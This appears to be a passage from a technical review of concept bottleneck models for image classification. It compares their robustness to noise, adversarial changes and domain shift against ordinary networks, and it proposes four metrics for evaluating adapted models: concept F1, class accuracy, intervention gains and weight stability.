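Deliberate attacks gave a different ranking. When an algorithm searched for the most damaging small change to the latent vector, the CBM kept its label on 23.5% of pictures and the ResNet on 8%. When it attacked the generator's concepts instead, the CBM did worse than the ResNet, at 41% against 44%, and under a weaker attack the figures were 60.5% and 72%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck suppresses some irrelevant variation but also gives an attacker another target. The changes introduced by a hospital's new scanner aren't chosen to cause the most damage, so the results for random noise are probably more relevant to domain shift.

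### Why the verdict reverses

On the original RIVAL-10 task, the CBM and the ResNet almost never changed their labels under latent noise, because the ten classes are so different. Zhang and colleagues therefore added classes that were either similar to the existing ones or unlike them. With ten similar classes and moderate latent noise, the CBM changed 7.4% of its labels and the ResNet 9.9%.

This makes sense if most of the noise affects features that no concept measures. Similar classes lie close together, so a small irrelevant change can move an input across an ordinary classifier's decision boundary, while a CBM's concept predictions may stay the same. But if the noise alters one of the few concepts that separate two similar classes, the CBM has little other information to tell them apart.

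Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend bottlenecks for tasks with similar classes, provided that the concepts are well chosen, but a result in their appendix weakens this advice. When they used DenseNet-161 instead of ResNet-50 on the same ten similar classes, the CBM changed 12.2% of its labels and the ordinary network changed 9.1%.

Changing the concept list reversed the result too. With DenseNet-161, ten added dissimilar classes and five swapped concepts, the figures were:

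| Concepts in the list | Labels changed, DenseNet | Labels changed, CBM |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.3% | 7.1% |
| 27 | 4.1% | 2.0% |

Part of this may come from the test rather than the model. Lengthening the list from 18 to 27 concepts also changes the generator's concepts, so five swaps affect a smaller share of them. The ordinary network doesn't use the list, yet its rate with ten swaps fell from 35.5% to 14.2% when the list was lengthened. Isolating the effect of the CBM's concepts would require keeping the generator and the swaps fixed and changing only the list inside the classifier.

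On the original ten classes, the list had little effect. With 27 concepts and ten swaps, the CBM changed 9.3% of its labels and the ResNet 9.4%. With 36 concepts, the CBM changed 3.1% and the ResNet 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the extra concepts were correlated or unevenly useful.

The results cover only generated images and post-hoc CBMs with frozen networks. A CBM that learns its concept predictor from labelled images could behave differently.

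### Which costs are real trade-offs

A narrow bottleneck can lower accuracy, a richer one can leak information beyond its concepts, and adaptation can change what the explanation means. These three problems are easy to confuse.

How much a narrow bottleneck hurts performance depends on the concept set. On any single distribution, the best possible classifier that sees only the concepts cannot beat the best one that sees the whole image. But a trained classifier may rely on image features that mislead it after a shift, and leaving those features out then helps. KnoBo and LaBo differed by 69 points on the reversed hospital test, although both predict labels from named concepts. The corrupted CIFAR results show a loss, but only for two concept lists, and a list that described the objects better might reduce it.

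Leakage is the best-supported trade-off. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' noise test, a residual helped on clean images but made corrections much less useful on noisy ones. MixCEM reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Label accuracy alone would often miss leakage. In Xu and colleagues' tests without adaptation, concept embedding models had higher label accuracy than plain CBMs on four of the six bird and digit transfers. The embedding models' concept F1 was about two points lower on all three bird transfers, and lower on one of the three digit transfers. These results show that a richer representation can improve label accuracy without improving concept prediction, though they don't measure leakage directly.

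Plain CBMs have a related tradeoff between accuracy and how much interventions help. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities instead of raw scores to the label predictor of their joint bird model, interventions worked better, but species error before any intervention rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

It is still unknown whether keeping explanations stable during adaptation reduces accuracy. CONDA made land count as evidence for a waterbird, but interpretability did not cause this problem, since an ordinary network could learn the same reversal without anyone noticing. Moving the concept directions could change what the concepts mean, and this step was unnecessary on Waterbirds and MetaShift. It helped on corrupted images, where it may have restored the concepts' original meanings, but Choi and colleagues had no concept labels to check this.

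### Four results to report together

An evaluation of an adapted CBM should report concept F1 in the target domain, class accuracy, the effect of interventions, and how much the concept-to-label weights changed, because any one of these can look good while another is poor.

Researchers should report concept F1 separately for present concepts, in both the source and target domains, using labels for individual images. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) warns that CUB's usual majority-vote labels introduce artefacts. CUB also records the positions of 15 body parts and whether each is visible, so researchers could at least exclude concepts whose body part is hidden, as Koh and colleagues did for interventions.

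Researchers should compare a concept bottleneck model's class accuracy, including accuracy on the worst class, with that of a model that has the same features and concept labels but no bottleneck. Otherwise, they can mistake a gain from the concept labels for a gain from the bottleneck.

The useful measure of interventions is the gain from correcting the same share of concepts in each domain. A model's accuracy before correction doesn't predict this gain well. Koh and colleagues found that x-ray models with a linear label predictor responded less to corrections than models with a three-layer one, although both had similar task and concept accuracy beforehand. Medical results also vary by dataset, as He and colleagues note, because interventions on images from new domains often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently improve performance.

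Weight stability can be the cosine similarity between a class's weights before and after adaptation. Take the invented waterbird model with a weight of 2 on water and 1 on webbed feet. Two different repairs could both reach 100% accuracy in the target domain, given suitable thresholds:

| Weights after adaptation | Cosine with the original weights | If the old backgrounds return |
|---|---|---|
| water −2, webbed feet 1 | −0.60 | every label is wrong |
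| water 0, webbed feet 3 | 0.45 | every label is right |

Researchers should also publish the signs of the weights. Choi and colleagues' picture of CONDA's weights shows only the positive ones, so it would omit a concept that had become strong evidence against a class.

A high cosine isn't sufficient either. CONDA's first step changes the concept directions but not the label weights. After that step the cosine is exactly 1 even if "webbed feet" now responds to water, and only the concept F1 would show the change.
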